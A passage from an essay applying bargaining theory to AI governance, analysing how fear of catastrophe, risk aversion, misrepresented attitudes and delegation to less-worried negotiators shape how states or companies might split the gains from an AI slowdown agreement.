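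Believing that extinction is likely can also make a party impatient. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) compares the risk of human extinction with the ordinary risk of death. People can partly offset their own mortality by having children who will outlive them, but extinction would kill the children too. In every scenario in the paper, the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because it is better to consume before the disaster. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, impatience reduces a party's share. When offers follow quickly, two risk-neutral parties divide the prize in inverse proportion to their discount rates. If both discount at 1 percent a year, but one adds a 1 percent annual chance of extinction before the talks end, that party would get only a third.

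### When the deal is dangerous

In the table's last row, only a deal creates danger. The parties might be considering a joint project that neither could carry out alone, and they gain nothing if they walk away. The more fearful party now gets 61 percent, because a smaller share would not compensate it for the risk.

This is the kind of exception that Roth and Rothblum identified, in which a deal could leave a party worse off than no deal. They assumed the no-deal outcome is certain, and worked out when risk aversion helps a party under Nash's solution, hurts it or makes no difference.

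For example, suppose two parties can't divide a prize of 100 units but can divide the chances of winning it, and the loser gets nothing. Without a deal, each gets a sure 25 units. A risk-neutral party values that as much as a 25 percent chance of winning, while a party with square-root utility values it as much as a 50 percent chance. Nash's solution adds the same amount to each of these chances, so the risk-averse party gets a 62.5 percent chance of winning and its opponent gets 37.5 percent.

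If having no deal leaves the parties with nothing, just as losing does, they split the chances of winning evenly whatever their attitudes to risk. But if the loser gets 25 and no deal still leaves them with nothing, every possible result of the deal is better than no deal. The cautious party is then at the usual disadvantage and gets only a one-in-six chance of winning.

The cautious party's larger share in the dangerous project is only compensation, so being afraid leaves it no better off. If both parties had a catastrophe cost of 1, each would gain 0.35 from the project. If one party's cost rose to 3, each would gain only 0.25. At a cost of 8, the fearful party would get 89 percent of the prize, but neither party would gain anything. At any higher cost, no deal would be acceptable to both.

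### When both outcomes are risky

A deal and a race would usually both carry some danger. In *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990) extended the analysis to cases where the no-deal outcome is also uncertain, and found that risk aversion is not always a disadvantage there either. Li, Sun and colleagues explain why this is so for a common family of utility curves in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*.

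Their method replaces each risky outcome with the sure amount a party would accept instead. The parties then divide the sure equivalent of the deal minus the sure equivalents of what each would get without it. When one party becomes more risk-averse, it becomes more eager to settle, which helps its opponent, but the amount to be divided also changes. If the deal is certain and the alternative is risky, the amount grows because the party now values the alternative less, so the opponent gains from both the party's eagerness and the larger amount. If the deal is risky and the alternative is certain, the amount shrinks, and the opponent can end up worse off.

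When both a deal and having no deal are risky, the outcome depends on which is riskier. In an example with normally distributed incomes, Li and colleagues show that the amount to be divided grows with a party's risk aversion if that party's income without a deal varies more than its part of the income under the deal. This comparison corresponds to the one between p and q in the catastrophe model.

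Bargainers can pass the financial risks in these papers to each other, unlike the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *Sharing a Risky Cake* (Baqaee and Watt, 2010), two parties divide a prize before they know how large it will be. If one is risk-neutral, the other is risk-averse, and they agree about the probabilities, Nash's solution gives the risk-averse party a fixed amount whatever happens. The risk-neutral party bears all the uncertainty and charges for doing so. The more risk-averse the other party is, the smaller its fixed amount.

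Insurance therefore restores the disadvantage, even though the deal itself is risky. If the main worry about a joint AI project is that it might lose money, a bolder partner can take over that risk at a price. But nobody can sell insurance against extinction, because no one would be left to pay or collect. A fearful party that joins a dangerous project has to bear its own part of the danger, so it can ask for a larger share of the prize if all goes well.

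Bearing a financial risk can be an advantage when nobody else can take over the risk. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* describes a 2008 result by White in which the party exposed to the uncertain part of a deal benefits from that exposure. Under a common assumption about utility, uncertainty makes extra income more valuable to them on average, so that party behaves as if it were more patient.

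Disagreement about probabilities also has a different effect when the risk is extinction. Baqaee and Watt find that when parties disagree, an optimistic but risk-averse party may take on more risk than a pessimistic party that likes gambling. In effect, the parties bet against each other, and each takes more of the prize in the circumstances it thinks more likely. A government that expects extinction can't profit from such a bet because it could never collect. It has to act on its pessimism by paying for safety or refusing to take part.

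### Which case do AI agreements resemble?

Agreements to slow down resemble the case where the race is risky and the deal is safe. Amodei's waiting period and the American and Chinese regime in *Plan A* are both meant to make development safer. If they work, p is greater than q, and the more fearful party gets the smaller share.

The effect could be large. With the 75 and 40 percent chances of catastrophe in Gan's scenario, each unit of difference between the parties' losses from a catastrophe lowers the more fearful party's share by 29 percentage points. A difference of about 1.7 would reduce that share to zero, leaving the party only the added safety.

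Fear would be an advantage in a negotiation over pooling chips and researchers to build a more powerful system sooner. It would also help a government negotiating with a company that wants permission to build something dangerous. But fear helps in these cases only if the fearful party can prevent the project by refusing. If the company can move to another country, or the prospective partner can build the same system alone, refusing doesn't make the world much safer. In the model, p then rises towards q, and the fearful party's share falls back towards a half. The leading AI powers can each race without the other's consent, so dangerous joint projects are a poor guide to bargaining between them.

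A single deal can include some terms that reduce the danger and others that increase it. Suppose American officials think that a joint slowdown would cut the danger from 10 percent to zero, but that also selling China more advanced chips would add 5 points. The whole package would then cut the danger by 5 points, and a United States with a catastrophe cost of 3 against China's 1 would get 44.7 percent of the gains instead of 40. Because the Americans fear selling the chips, China would have to offer more to get them.

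The parties may disagree about which case they are in. A government that expects a slowdown to help a reckless third country catch up may think the deal is more dangerous than the race. It will then ask for compensation for signing, while a counterpart that expects the deal to reduce the danger is willing to make concessions for it. The split therefore depends on how each side thinks the agreement changes the danger, as well as on how much it fears the danger.

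### How much risk is the prize worth?

A catastrophe cost of 3 is arbitrary. Research on how much danger people should accept in return for economic growth gives some idea of a realistic value. It also shows that flattening utility can affect a bargain indirectly, because the less a party values extra wealth, the worse extinction is in comparison.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, calculates how long society should keep using AI if it raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer. In the model, society should keep using AI until the multiple reaches ten, the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk.

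How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. When the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When the coefficient is 2, a doubling of consumption makes an extra dollar only a quarter as valuable, and society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent.

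Jones doesn't calculate a catastrophe cost, but the same assumptions imply one. It is the utility of being alive at today's level of consumption, divided by the extra utility from the whole prize.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Total extinction risk worth accepting, Jones | Catastrophe cost if the prize doubles consumption | Catastrophe cost if the prize multiplies consumption by 55 |
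|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 8.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 12 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 2% | 16 | 12 |

Suppose two governments agree about the probability of extinction and the value of a life today, and each could gain a 55-fold rise in consumption. If one has a coefficient of 1 and the other a coefficient of 2, their catastrophe costs differ by 4.6. In a deal that removes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the second government would get about 27 percent of the prize. This calculation treats half the prize as half as valuable as the whole, so it leaves out the direct effect of flattening utility, which would usually reduce the second government's share further.

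Jones also finds that the answer depends heavily on the probability of disaster. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio of growth to risk is five, which is below six, and society should stop at once under all three coefficients. A disagreement between governments over one percentage point of annual risk could therefore matter as much as a large difference in their attitudes to risk.

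Even infinite wealth doesn't justify much risk if utility flattens quickly. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it would justify a one-time extinction risk of about 7 percent, and with a coefficient of 3, only 2.6 percent. But with a coefficient of 1 or less, it would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that the gains from a boom are much more likely to outweigh the risk of extinction when the coefficient is 1 or less.

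Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does, because their value doesn't diminish in the same way. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable one-time risk would rise from about 5 percent to 29 percent with a coefficient of 2, and from about 2 percent to 26.5 percent with a coefficient of 3. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A leader who shares that view may fully accept the warnings about extinction and still have a low catastrophe cost, because the potential gains include decades of extra life.

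Self-interest alone is still enough to justify considerable fear. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the danger from AI is worthwhile even if we give no weight to future generations.

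Caring more about future generations can make a party accept less risk from AI or more, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In Jones's 2023 model, if AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 percent to about 3 percent with a coefficient of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population in these calculations. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and a government that agreed would accept less risk.

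## Does it pay to pretend to be less afraid?

The examples so far assume that each party knows how much the other fears failed talks or a catastrophe, but real rivals learn this partly from what the other side tells them. A frightened party may claim to fear catastrophe less than it does, and if its rival believes the claim, it gets a larger share. But a rival that expects the lie has little reason to believe it, and if both sides lie, they may conclude that no deal is worth making.

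### Lying about attitudes to risk

Economists analyse such lies with a distortion game. Each party announces a utility function, which may not be its true one, and Nash's bargaining solution determines the split from the two announcements. The parties then judge the split by their true utilities.

Against a risk-neutral opponent, the square-root bargainer from the earlier examples gets 33 of the 100 units if it is honest and 50 if it claims to be risk-neutral. This lie helps whatever the opponent announces, because by the 1981 theorem a party's share grows as its announced utility becomes less concave. If the game allows only risk-averse or risk-neutral announcements, the straight line of risk neutrality is the least concave option, so claiming it is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other announcement does better, whatever the other party does. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash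 theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) showed this for the division of a single good. Both parties claim to be risk-neutral, and they split the good evenly.

Risk aversion is no disadvantage in this game. Two bargainers with square-root utility split evenly if both are honest. If only one pretends to be risk-neutral, it gets two thirds, and if both pretend, they split evenly again. When one party really is less risk-averse, the game favours the more cautious one, because a risk-neutral party has no risk aversion to hide.

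Most negotiations cover several goods. Kannai's *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (1977) deals with the case where each party already knows how the other ranks sure packages, such as how many inspections it would accept for a given quantity of chips. The best lie is then the least concave utility that fits this ranking. If the rankings are private too, the parties can also lie about which items they want, and neither has a dominant strategy. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) found that some equilibria are still quite reasonable, in that the parties get what they would have bought, given their true preferences, in a market with equal incomes and the same prices. This holds for both Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but nothing guarantees that the parties will reach such an equilibrium when they lie.

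Protection from a shared catastrophe is harder to bargain over than chips because it is a public good, so both parties enjoy the same protection whoever pays for it. Paul Samuelson observed in 1954 that each person gains by pretending to have "less interest in a given collective consumption activity" than they really have (quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) models parties that can lie about their preferences while negotiating how much of a public good to produce and who pays for it. In some equilibria, each party's contribution still reflects what the good is truly worth to it, but under some bargaining rules the lies waste part of the possible gains.

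### Claiming to like risk

Crawford and Varian's result depends on a rule that no party may claim to be risk-loving, meaning that it prefers a gamble to a sure amount with the same average. An arbitrator could enforce that rule, but Gómez (2003) argues in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* that without one, a party willing to lie about its utility has no reason to stop at claiming risk neutrality. He therefore also allows parties to claim to be risk-loving.

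With this change, neither party has a dominant strategy, and the game has many equilibria. Gómez's example is equivalent to the square-root bargainer facing a risk-neutral opponent. The cautious party got one third under honesty and half in the restricted game. If the game allows any claim, the cautious party can get anything from a quarter to a half.

These limits arise because, in Gómez's model, a coin toss gives everything to one party if the two are too greedy for their claims to be compatible. The square-root bargainer values this toss as much as a sure 25 units, and the risk-neutral party values it as much as a sure 50, so the first won't agree to less than 25 and the second won't agree to less than 50.

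Whoever commits first has an advantage. Suppose the risk-neutral party goes first and claims to like gambling so much that it values the coin toss as highly as a sure 75 units. Under Nash's solution, each party gets at least half of its announced maximum utility, so this claim amounts to a demand for 75 units. The cautious party can do no better than accept the remaining 25. If the cautious party goes first, it can claim to be risk-neutral and get 50.

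If both parties claim to need 75 units, they end up with the coin toss. Neither gains by backing down alone, because the other's claim would leave it with only 25 units. Yet both would prefer a deal that gave the cautious party 40 and its opponent 60. The winner of an AI race may take nearly everything, so Gómez's coin toss is closer to a race than the usual assumption that failed talks leave both sides with nothing, though it leaves out the danger a race may create.

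*Lying in negotiations*, a forum post, argues more generally that a liar who knows an honest party's utility can get any outcome the bargaining rule would produce for some possible partner, by claiming to have that partner's utility. This holds for any rule that depends only on the parties' utilities and the no-deal outcome. The honest party can defend itself by studying the opponent's history and reactions, or by keeping its own utility secret. AI company leaders who publish long essays about the danger have largely given up the second defence.

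### When both sides hide their fear of catastrophe

Negotiators sometimes pretend not to want something that both sides want, so they can demand a concession in return. In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) found that participants in a laboratory simulation did this in 28 percent of their negotiations. A government could do the same in AI talks by demanding chips in return for a safety measure it already wanted.

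The catastrophe model shows when such a lie works and when it backfires. As before, suppose a race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a deal removes that danger, and the parties' catastrophe costs are 3 and 1. But now each party expects to get 60 percent of the prize if the race ends well. Together they are too optimistic, because their expected shares add up to more than the whole prize.

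Racing is worth 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.24 of the prize to the more fearful party, and 0.44 to the other. A deal is worth 1 in total, so the parties have a joint gain of 0.32 to divide. If they are honest, the more fearful party gets 40 percent of the prize and each gains 0.16 over racing.

If both instead claim that a catastrophe would do them no harm, racing appears to be worth 0.54 to each, or 1.08 in total. By their claims, a deal would leave them 0.08 worse off in total than racing, so no division seems acceptable to both, and they race. The table shows how much each party actually gains over racing when it is honest and when it makes this claim.

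| Who claims a cost of zero | More fearful party's share | Its true gain | Other party's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Only the more fearful party | 55% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Only the other party | 35% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Both | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Each party gains by lying to an honest rival, but does better to be honest if its rival is lying, because a poor deal is better than a race. Lying is therefore not a dominant strategy. The game resembles chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose each party must choose whether to be honest or claim zero without knowing what the other will do. In one equilibrium, the more fearful party lies about 83 percent of the time and the other lies 58 percent of the time, so nearly half of negotiations fail.

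The parties could also admit some of their fear. A deal looks worthwhile if their claimed costs add up to more than 0.8. If the claims add up to exactly 0.8 and the parties still sign when the stated gain is zero, neither wants to change its claim, because claiming more fear would reduce its share and claiming less would end the talks. The more fearful party can get anything from 46 to 54 percent in these equilibria, and it gets the most if it can commit to a claim of zero before its rival makes one. But because the stated gain is zero, even a slight misjudgement of the other side's claim would lose the deal.

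If both parties have claimed a cost of zero and can still revise their claims, either would gain by admitting to a cost of 0.8, but each would prefer the other to do it.

Pretending not to fear catastrophe destroys the deal only because both sides are optimistic about the race. If each expected 40 percent of the prize from a race that ended well, and both claimed to have no fear, the stated joint gain from a deal would still be 0.28. They would split the prize evenly, and the more fearful party would get more than it would by being honest. When both claim to have no fear, the deal fails only if each expects more than about 56 percent, because then only their fear of catastrophe makes a deal attractive.

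The political scientist James Fearon describes the same kind of optimism among states on the brink of war. In an example from his *Rationalist Explanations for War*, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is sure it would win, neither will accept less than $80, so they can't agree. Fearon argues that rational states with the same information would agree about their chances, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength or hide its weaknesses. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to states competing to build superintelligence.

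### Would a rival believe it?

The calculations so far assume that the rival believes whatever it hears, but Fearon explains why it often shouldn't. If one state based its demand on what the other said about its own willingness to fight, the other would say whatever brought the smallest demand, whether or not it was resolute. Resolute and irresolute states would then say the same thing, so the statement would carry no information. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

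The same reasoning applies to feigned indifference. Suppose a rival with a catastrophe cost of 1 thinks the other party's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The other party will claim a cost of 1 in either case, so the rival learns nothing from the claim. If the rival bargains as though the cost were 2, the average, the other party gets 45 percent. That is more than the 40 percent a frightened party would get if its rival knew the truth, but less than the 50 percent a calm one would get. A frightened party therefore benefits from the uncertainty without convincing anyone, while a calm party has a reason to look for a way to prove it is calm.

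Words can be informative if lying can hurt the liar. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models threatened states that can build arms, change alliances or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. In this model, talk alone can change beliefs about a state's intentions.

In an AI race, a government that claims not to fear catastrophe may prompt its rival to speed up. Suppose this adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe before any deal takes effect. A party with a catastrophe cost of 3 then loses at least 0.15 of the prize from the added danger, which is more than the 0.10 it would gain by passing as a party with a cost of 1. A party whose cost is 1 loses only about a third as much. The more fearful party may therefore not bluff, which would make other parties' claims not to fear catastrophe more believable.

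### Pretending to be more afraid

In Osborne's model, where two sides hold out until one gives in, a bold party can sometimes gain by seeming more afraid than it is. In one version, each party first chooses between a moderate demand and a larger one, both for more than half of the total. Osborne proves that this version has no equilibrium in which cautious parties make the moderate demand and bold ones make the larger, because a bold party would do better to make the moderate demand and pass as cautious.

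In this model, opponents concede faster when they think they are facing a cautious party, so a bold party that has fooled them can profit by waiting. Cautious parties gain nothing from being hard to tell apart from bold ones. If bold parties become more common on their own side, the cautious ones do as well as before and the bold ones do worse.

These results depend on each side conceding at random at exactly the right rate, and governments are unlikely to plan their concessions that way. Demands are also fixed in Osborne's model, so a party can't ask for more once it discovers that its opponent is frightened. When rivals can haggle over details such as the length of a waiting period, hiding fear seems more likely to help than exaggerating it.

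A more practical reason to exaggerate is to frighten the rival. In the catastrophe model, the split depends on the difference between the parties' costs, so making a rival more afraid increases a party's share just as hiding its own fear does. If a party with a cost of 3 persuades its rival that the rival's own cost is 3 rather than 1, the first party's share rises from 40 to 50 percent. Unlike feigned indifference, which makes a deal look less worthwhile, this lie raises the apparent joint gain, from 0.32 to 0.52 with the optimistic expectations above. But exaggeration may persuade people to accept a slowdown they don't need. An alarmist may also hope to slow a rival without offering anything in return, for example by persuading a government to regulate it.

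Critics often accuse AI companies of doing this. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests, in this case by imposing rules that hold back its competitors. After Anthropic warned about a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that such warnings were meant to get open-source models regulated, according to Fortune. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei answered similar criticism in August 2026 by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies with low revenue.

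The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the fear is sincere. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He adds that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

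This is strong evidence that the companies' leaders didn't invent the danger for commercial reasons. But people who are sincerely afraid can still propose the remedies that suit them best. In his September essay on slowing down, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese reader could believe that Amodei is frightened and still see the proposal as an attempt to keep China behind.

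Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, objects that the companies calling for a slowdown are still acquiring computing power and building new models. That behavior is weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that feared catastrophe might also fear falling behind if it slowed down alone.

Warning about AI's risks can also cost a company money. By a Financial Times count, about 5 in every 1,000 words that Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. In June, Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics accused the company of helping to cause the ban, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Anthropic's warnings are easier to believe if it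 gave them knowing that they could lose it foreign customers.

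## Can a state or company make itself care less, and what happens to its caution?

A rival that expects a bluff will discount it, so a party that wants to gain from seeming unafraid has a reason to become unafraid. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates this with a house sale. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000. Schelling's answer is to "make it true", because a true claim is easier to prove than a false one.

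The buyer could do this in two ways. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would be worth only $16,000 to him. He would pay less but be no better off, because the house would also be worth less to him. Alternatively, he could make a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer still values the house at $20,000, so he comes out $4,000 ahead.

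A party that fears an AI catastrophe has similar options. It can hand the talks to someone less worried, which resembles the bet because the party keeps its own fear and judges the result by it. Or it can cultivate indifference until it really fears catastrophe less, which resembles moving the business. The first option can turn into the second if a negotiator chosen for being calm also decides how carefully the state or company builds AI.

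### Sending someone less worried

In the catastrophe model, suppose a race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a deal carries none. A party with a catastrophe cost of 3 then gets 40 percent of the prize in a deal with a rival whose cost is 1. If the party gives full authority over the deal to a negotiator whose own cost is zero, the negotiator gets 55 percent. If each side expects 0.4 of the prize from a race without a catastrophe, the party's gain over racing, measured using its own cost of 3, rises from 0.34 to 0.49.

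This works only if the party can't overrule its negotiator when the rival holds out. Schelling describes two ways to ensure that. A board of directors can authorise an agent to pay up to $16,000 and then be unable to meet for months. Or the agent can have its own reasons to be tough, like an insurance company that carries out its threats to sue because it will face other claimants later.

Choosing an agent is much like choosing which utility function to announce, so the distortion games of the previous section apply here too. In Burtraw's *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (1993), principals (the parties who appoint the agents) can't convey their instructions perfectly, so the agents sometimes fail to agree. Delegation reduces the disadvantage of being risk-averse but doesn't remove it.

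If both sides delegate, the advantage may vanish. In *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, Stephen Jones finds that two parties who appoint negotiators to divide goods often both do worse than if they had negotiated in person. One may gain at the other's expense, but they never both gain.

Two countries bargaining over a public good, such as cleaner air, can do even worse. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, has each country divide one unit of resources between the public good, which both countries enjoy, and a private good such as health care. A citizen's utility is the total amount of the public good plus a personal weight times the logarithm of their country's private good. In the example, the principal in each country has a weight of 0.2 and can appoint a citizen with a different weight to negotiate.

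The result depends on who decides what each country does if the talks fail. Segendorff calls it weak delegation when the principals take that decision back, and strong delegation when the agents keep it.

| Arrangement | Weight of the agents chosen | Resources each country puts into the public good | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | – | 80% | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.2 | 90% | 1.340 |
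| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 86% | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.5 | 75% | 1.223 |

Under strong delegation, the treaty provides less of the public good than the principals would have provided without a treaty. If negotiations broke down, an agent who cares little about the public good would supply little of it, so the other country's agent has more to fear from failure and concedes more. Each principal benefits from appointing such an agent whatever the other does, so both do it and both end up worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

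This mechanism differs from the one in the 1981 theorem. The agents chosen in Segendorff's model have more concave utility than their principals, which on its own would weaken them as bargainers. They do better anyway because they make the no-deal outcome worse for the other side.

Sending an envoy who negotiates on AI and then reports home resembles weak delegation. Strong delegation is more like having a president who both negotiates and controls the national AI programme, or a chief executive who does both for a company. In a second paper, Segendorff lets the principals choose how much power to grant, and they grant all of it, even though weak delegation leaves both of them better off than no talks.

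Giving agents full authority isn't always harmful. In Spycher and Winkler's model of climate treaties that countries can join or stay out of, agents who decide on both membership and emissions can bring about the best outcome for their principals. But a slowdown by the US and China needs both countries, so it is closer to Segendorff's case.

### Secret instructions

A tough negotiator helps only if the rival knows the negotiator is tough. Michael Katz proved in 1991 that hiring an agent doesn't change the possible equilibrium outcomes if the other side can't see the agent's contract. Koçkesen and Ok reply in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002) that even if the contract is secret, the other side can often see that there is an agent and may draw conclusions from that.

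In their example, a proposer can offer to keep $5 and give the responder $1, or to keep $1 and give the responder $5. A responder who negotiates in person will take the $1, since refusing leaves both with nothing. But the responder could instead hire an agent who is paid a fee only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. If the contract is public, the proposer offers $5. If it is secret, the proposer may still offer $5, reasoning that nobody would pay for an agent who would accept $1.

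In an experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), responders who used an agent with unobserved instructions got a smaller share, because proposers thought the agent would be more willing to accept a bad offer. This counts against relying on a secret mandate, though a simple laboratory game is a weak guide to diplomacy. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) finds that hidden delegation can help, depending among other things on whether the parties meet again and how likely the instructions are to leak.

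A leader with a long public record avoids the problem. Arvaniti and Habla (2020), in *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, suggest that appointing two of Donald Trump's nominees for environmental posts could signal to other governments that the United States saw little to gain from a climate agreement. One nominee was a coal lobbyist, and the other had called carbon dioxide the "gas of life".

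A party may also benefit from sending someone whose views are unknown. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2022) models a negotiation in which one side makes a single offer and the other side's delegate is equally likely to be tougher or softer than the principal. The proposer can make a generous offer that either type would accept or a less generous one that only the soft type would. With the right amount of uncertainty, the proposer chooses the generous offer. The two sides always reach a deal, though it provides too little of the public good. On average, the delegate is no less concerned than the principal, so this method doesn't require anyone to care less.

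### Electing someone less worried

The closest worked-out parallel to AI is the model of climate treaties in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* (Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, 2005). Two identical countries produce goods and pollute each other. Each elects a government by majority vote, so the median voter, whose views are in the middle of the range, decides who wins. The two governments then bargain over how much to produce and whether one should pay the other, and Nash's solution determines the result. If they fail to agree, each sets its own policy.

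*The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements* (Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard, 2011) summarises the result that each median voter elects a government that cares less about pollution than she does. Such a government would pollute more without a treaty and would mind the consequences less, so the other country has to offer it more to pollute less. Because both electorates reason this way, neither gains an advantage.

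When pollution spreads evenly over both countries, as greenhouse gases do, Buchholz and colleagues find that the prospect of bargaining leads voters in their model to elect governments that don't care about the environment at all. These governments sign a treaty that achieves nothing, because neither sees any damage to prevent. If negotiation were impossible, governments could be greener, pollution lower and the median voter better off than with a treaty.

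The extreme result depends on the assumption by Buchholz and colleagues that every extra tonne of pollution costs the same to cut. Arvaniti and Habla assume instead that each successive cut costs more. Voters still choose less concerned leaders, but two identical countries can both end up with leaders who put some value on the environment. If the countries differ, the one that suffers less from pollution has a strong incentive to choose a leader who cares little or nothing about it. In this model, bargaining reduces total emissions compared with no cooperation, though it may leave one country worse off.

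The AI case looks more like Arvaniti and Habla's. Amodei's argument for slowing down is that the first reduction in speed sacrifices little. A complete halt would presumably sacrifice far more. If so, strategic voting would weaken an AI agreement but not make it useless.

Arvaniti and Habla also find that when a treaty lets countries trade emission permits, each principal appoints an even less concerned agent, to receive a larger payment or make a smaller one. They conclude that for realistic costs and benefits, an agreement with fixed national limits is more likely to benefit both sides than one with permit trading. An AI agreement that exchanged chips or money for safety measures could create the same temptation. Equal limits on both sides, like the rising ceiling in *Plan A*, would leave less to gain from appearing unconcerned.

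Differences between countries can also soften the result. In a model by Altamirano Cabrera (2008), with two unequal countries and no payments, one country elects a government greener than its median voter, the other elects a less green one, and the treaty still cuts pollution. Roelfsema finds that when strict rules at home would drive polluting production abroad, voters who care strongly about the environment may choose leaders who care even more. But Arvaniti and Habla point out that Roelfsema's result fails if pollution harms everyone equally wherever it originates. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be harm of that kind.

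The mathematics of the climate models applies fairly well to AI. In Arvaniti and Habla's model, the harm to a country is total emissions multiplied by a number representing how much the country minds them. In the catastrophe model, it is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by k. In both, a party that minds less has a better alternative to a deal, and its recklessness endangers the other party as much as itself.

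The politics carries over less well. Voters rarely choose a president for the sake of one negotiation, and few would pick someone who disagrees with them about extinction to get more chips from China. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, and boards or investors choose the heads of companies. A board could prefer a bolder chief executive for bargaining reasons, but it could also prefer one just because it expected higher profits.

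An AI leader also can't be as indifferent as a politician in the climate model, who may attach no value to clean air. Even a leader with a catastrophe cost of zero wants to survive to enjoy the prize. On the other hand, voters who regret electing an unconcerned government can usually replace it before the climate changes much, but they may not get that chance with AI.

### When bold bargainers spread

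Indifference can become more common without anyone choosing it. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, imagine a population of people who differ in toughness and meet at random to bargain. Each can see how tough the other is and adjusts accordingly. Those who do well become more common, either because others copy them or because unsuccessful bargainers drop out. For a broad class of bargaining rules, the population ends up moderately tough, because soft bargainers give too much away and very tough ones lose too many deals.

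*What to maximize if you must* (2007) extends the idea well beyond bargaining. It shows that in almost every game, some distortion of a player's preferences benefits the player, and that natural selection of the more successful types won't remove it. A small distortion barely lowers the player's payoff directly, because a choice slightly off the best one is nearly as good. But it can change what opponents do enough to more than make up for that loss.

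In the catastrophe model, a party whose cost falls from 3 to 2.9 gets an extra half a percentage point of the prize. It also gives up some precautions, but only those it had thought barely worth taking. Its rival loses all the protection they gave and saves nothing. The two together can therefore lose a lot from a change that does almost no harm to the first party.

Toughness spreads less easily when opponents can't see it. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) studies a game where one side makes a single offer. Selection eliminates responders who reject low offers, unless the proposer can see that they are committed to rejecting them. In another game, where both sides make demands, tough behaviour survives and can waste almost everything the two sides could have shared. Little and Zeitzoff (2017) apply selection to international disputes in *A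 Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*. Actors who are tougher than their material interests justify get better terms but fight more, and the biases that evolve in these models inevitably lead to conflict.

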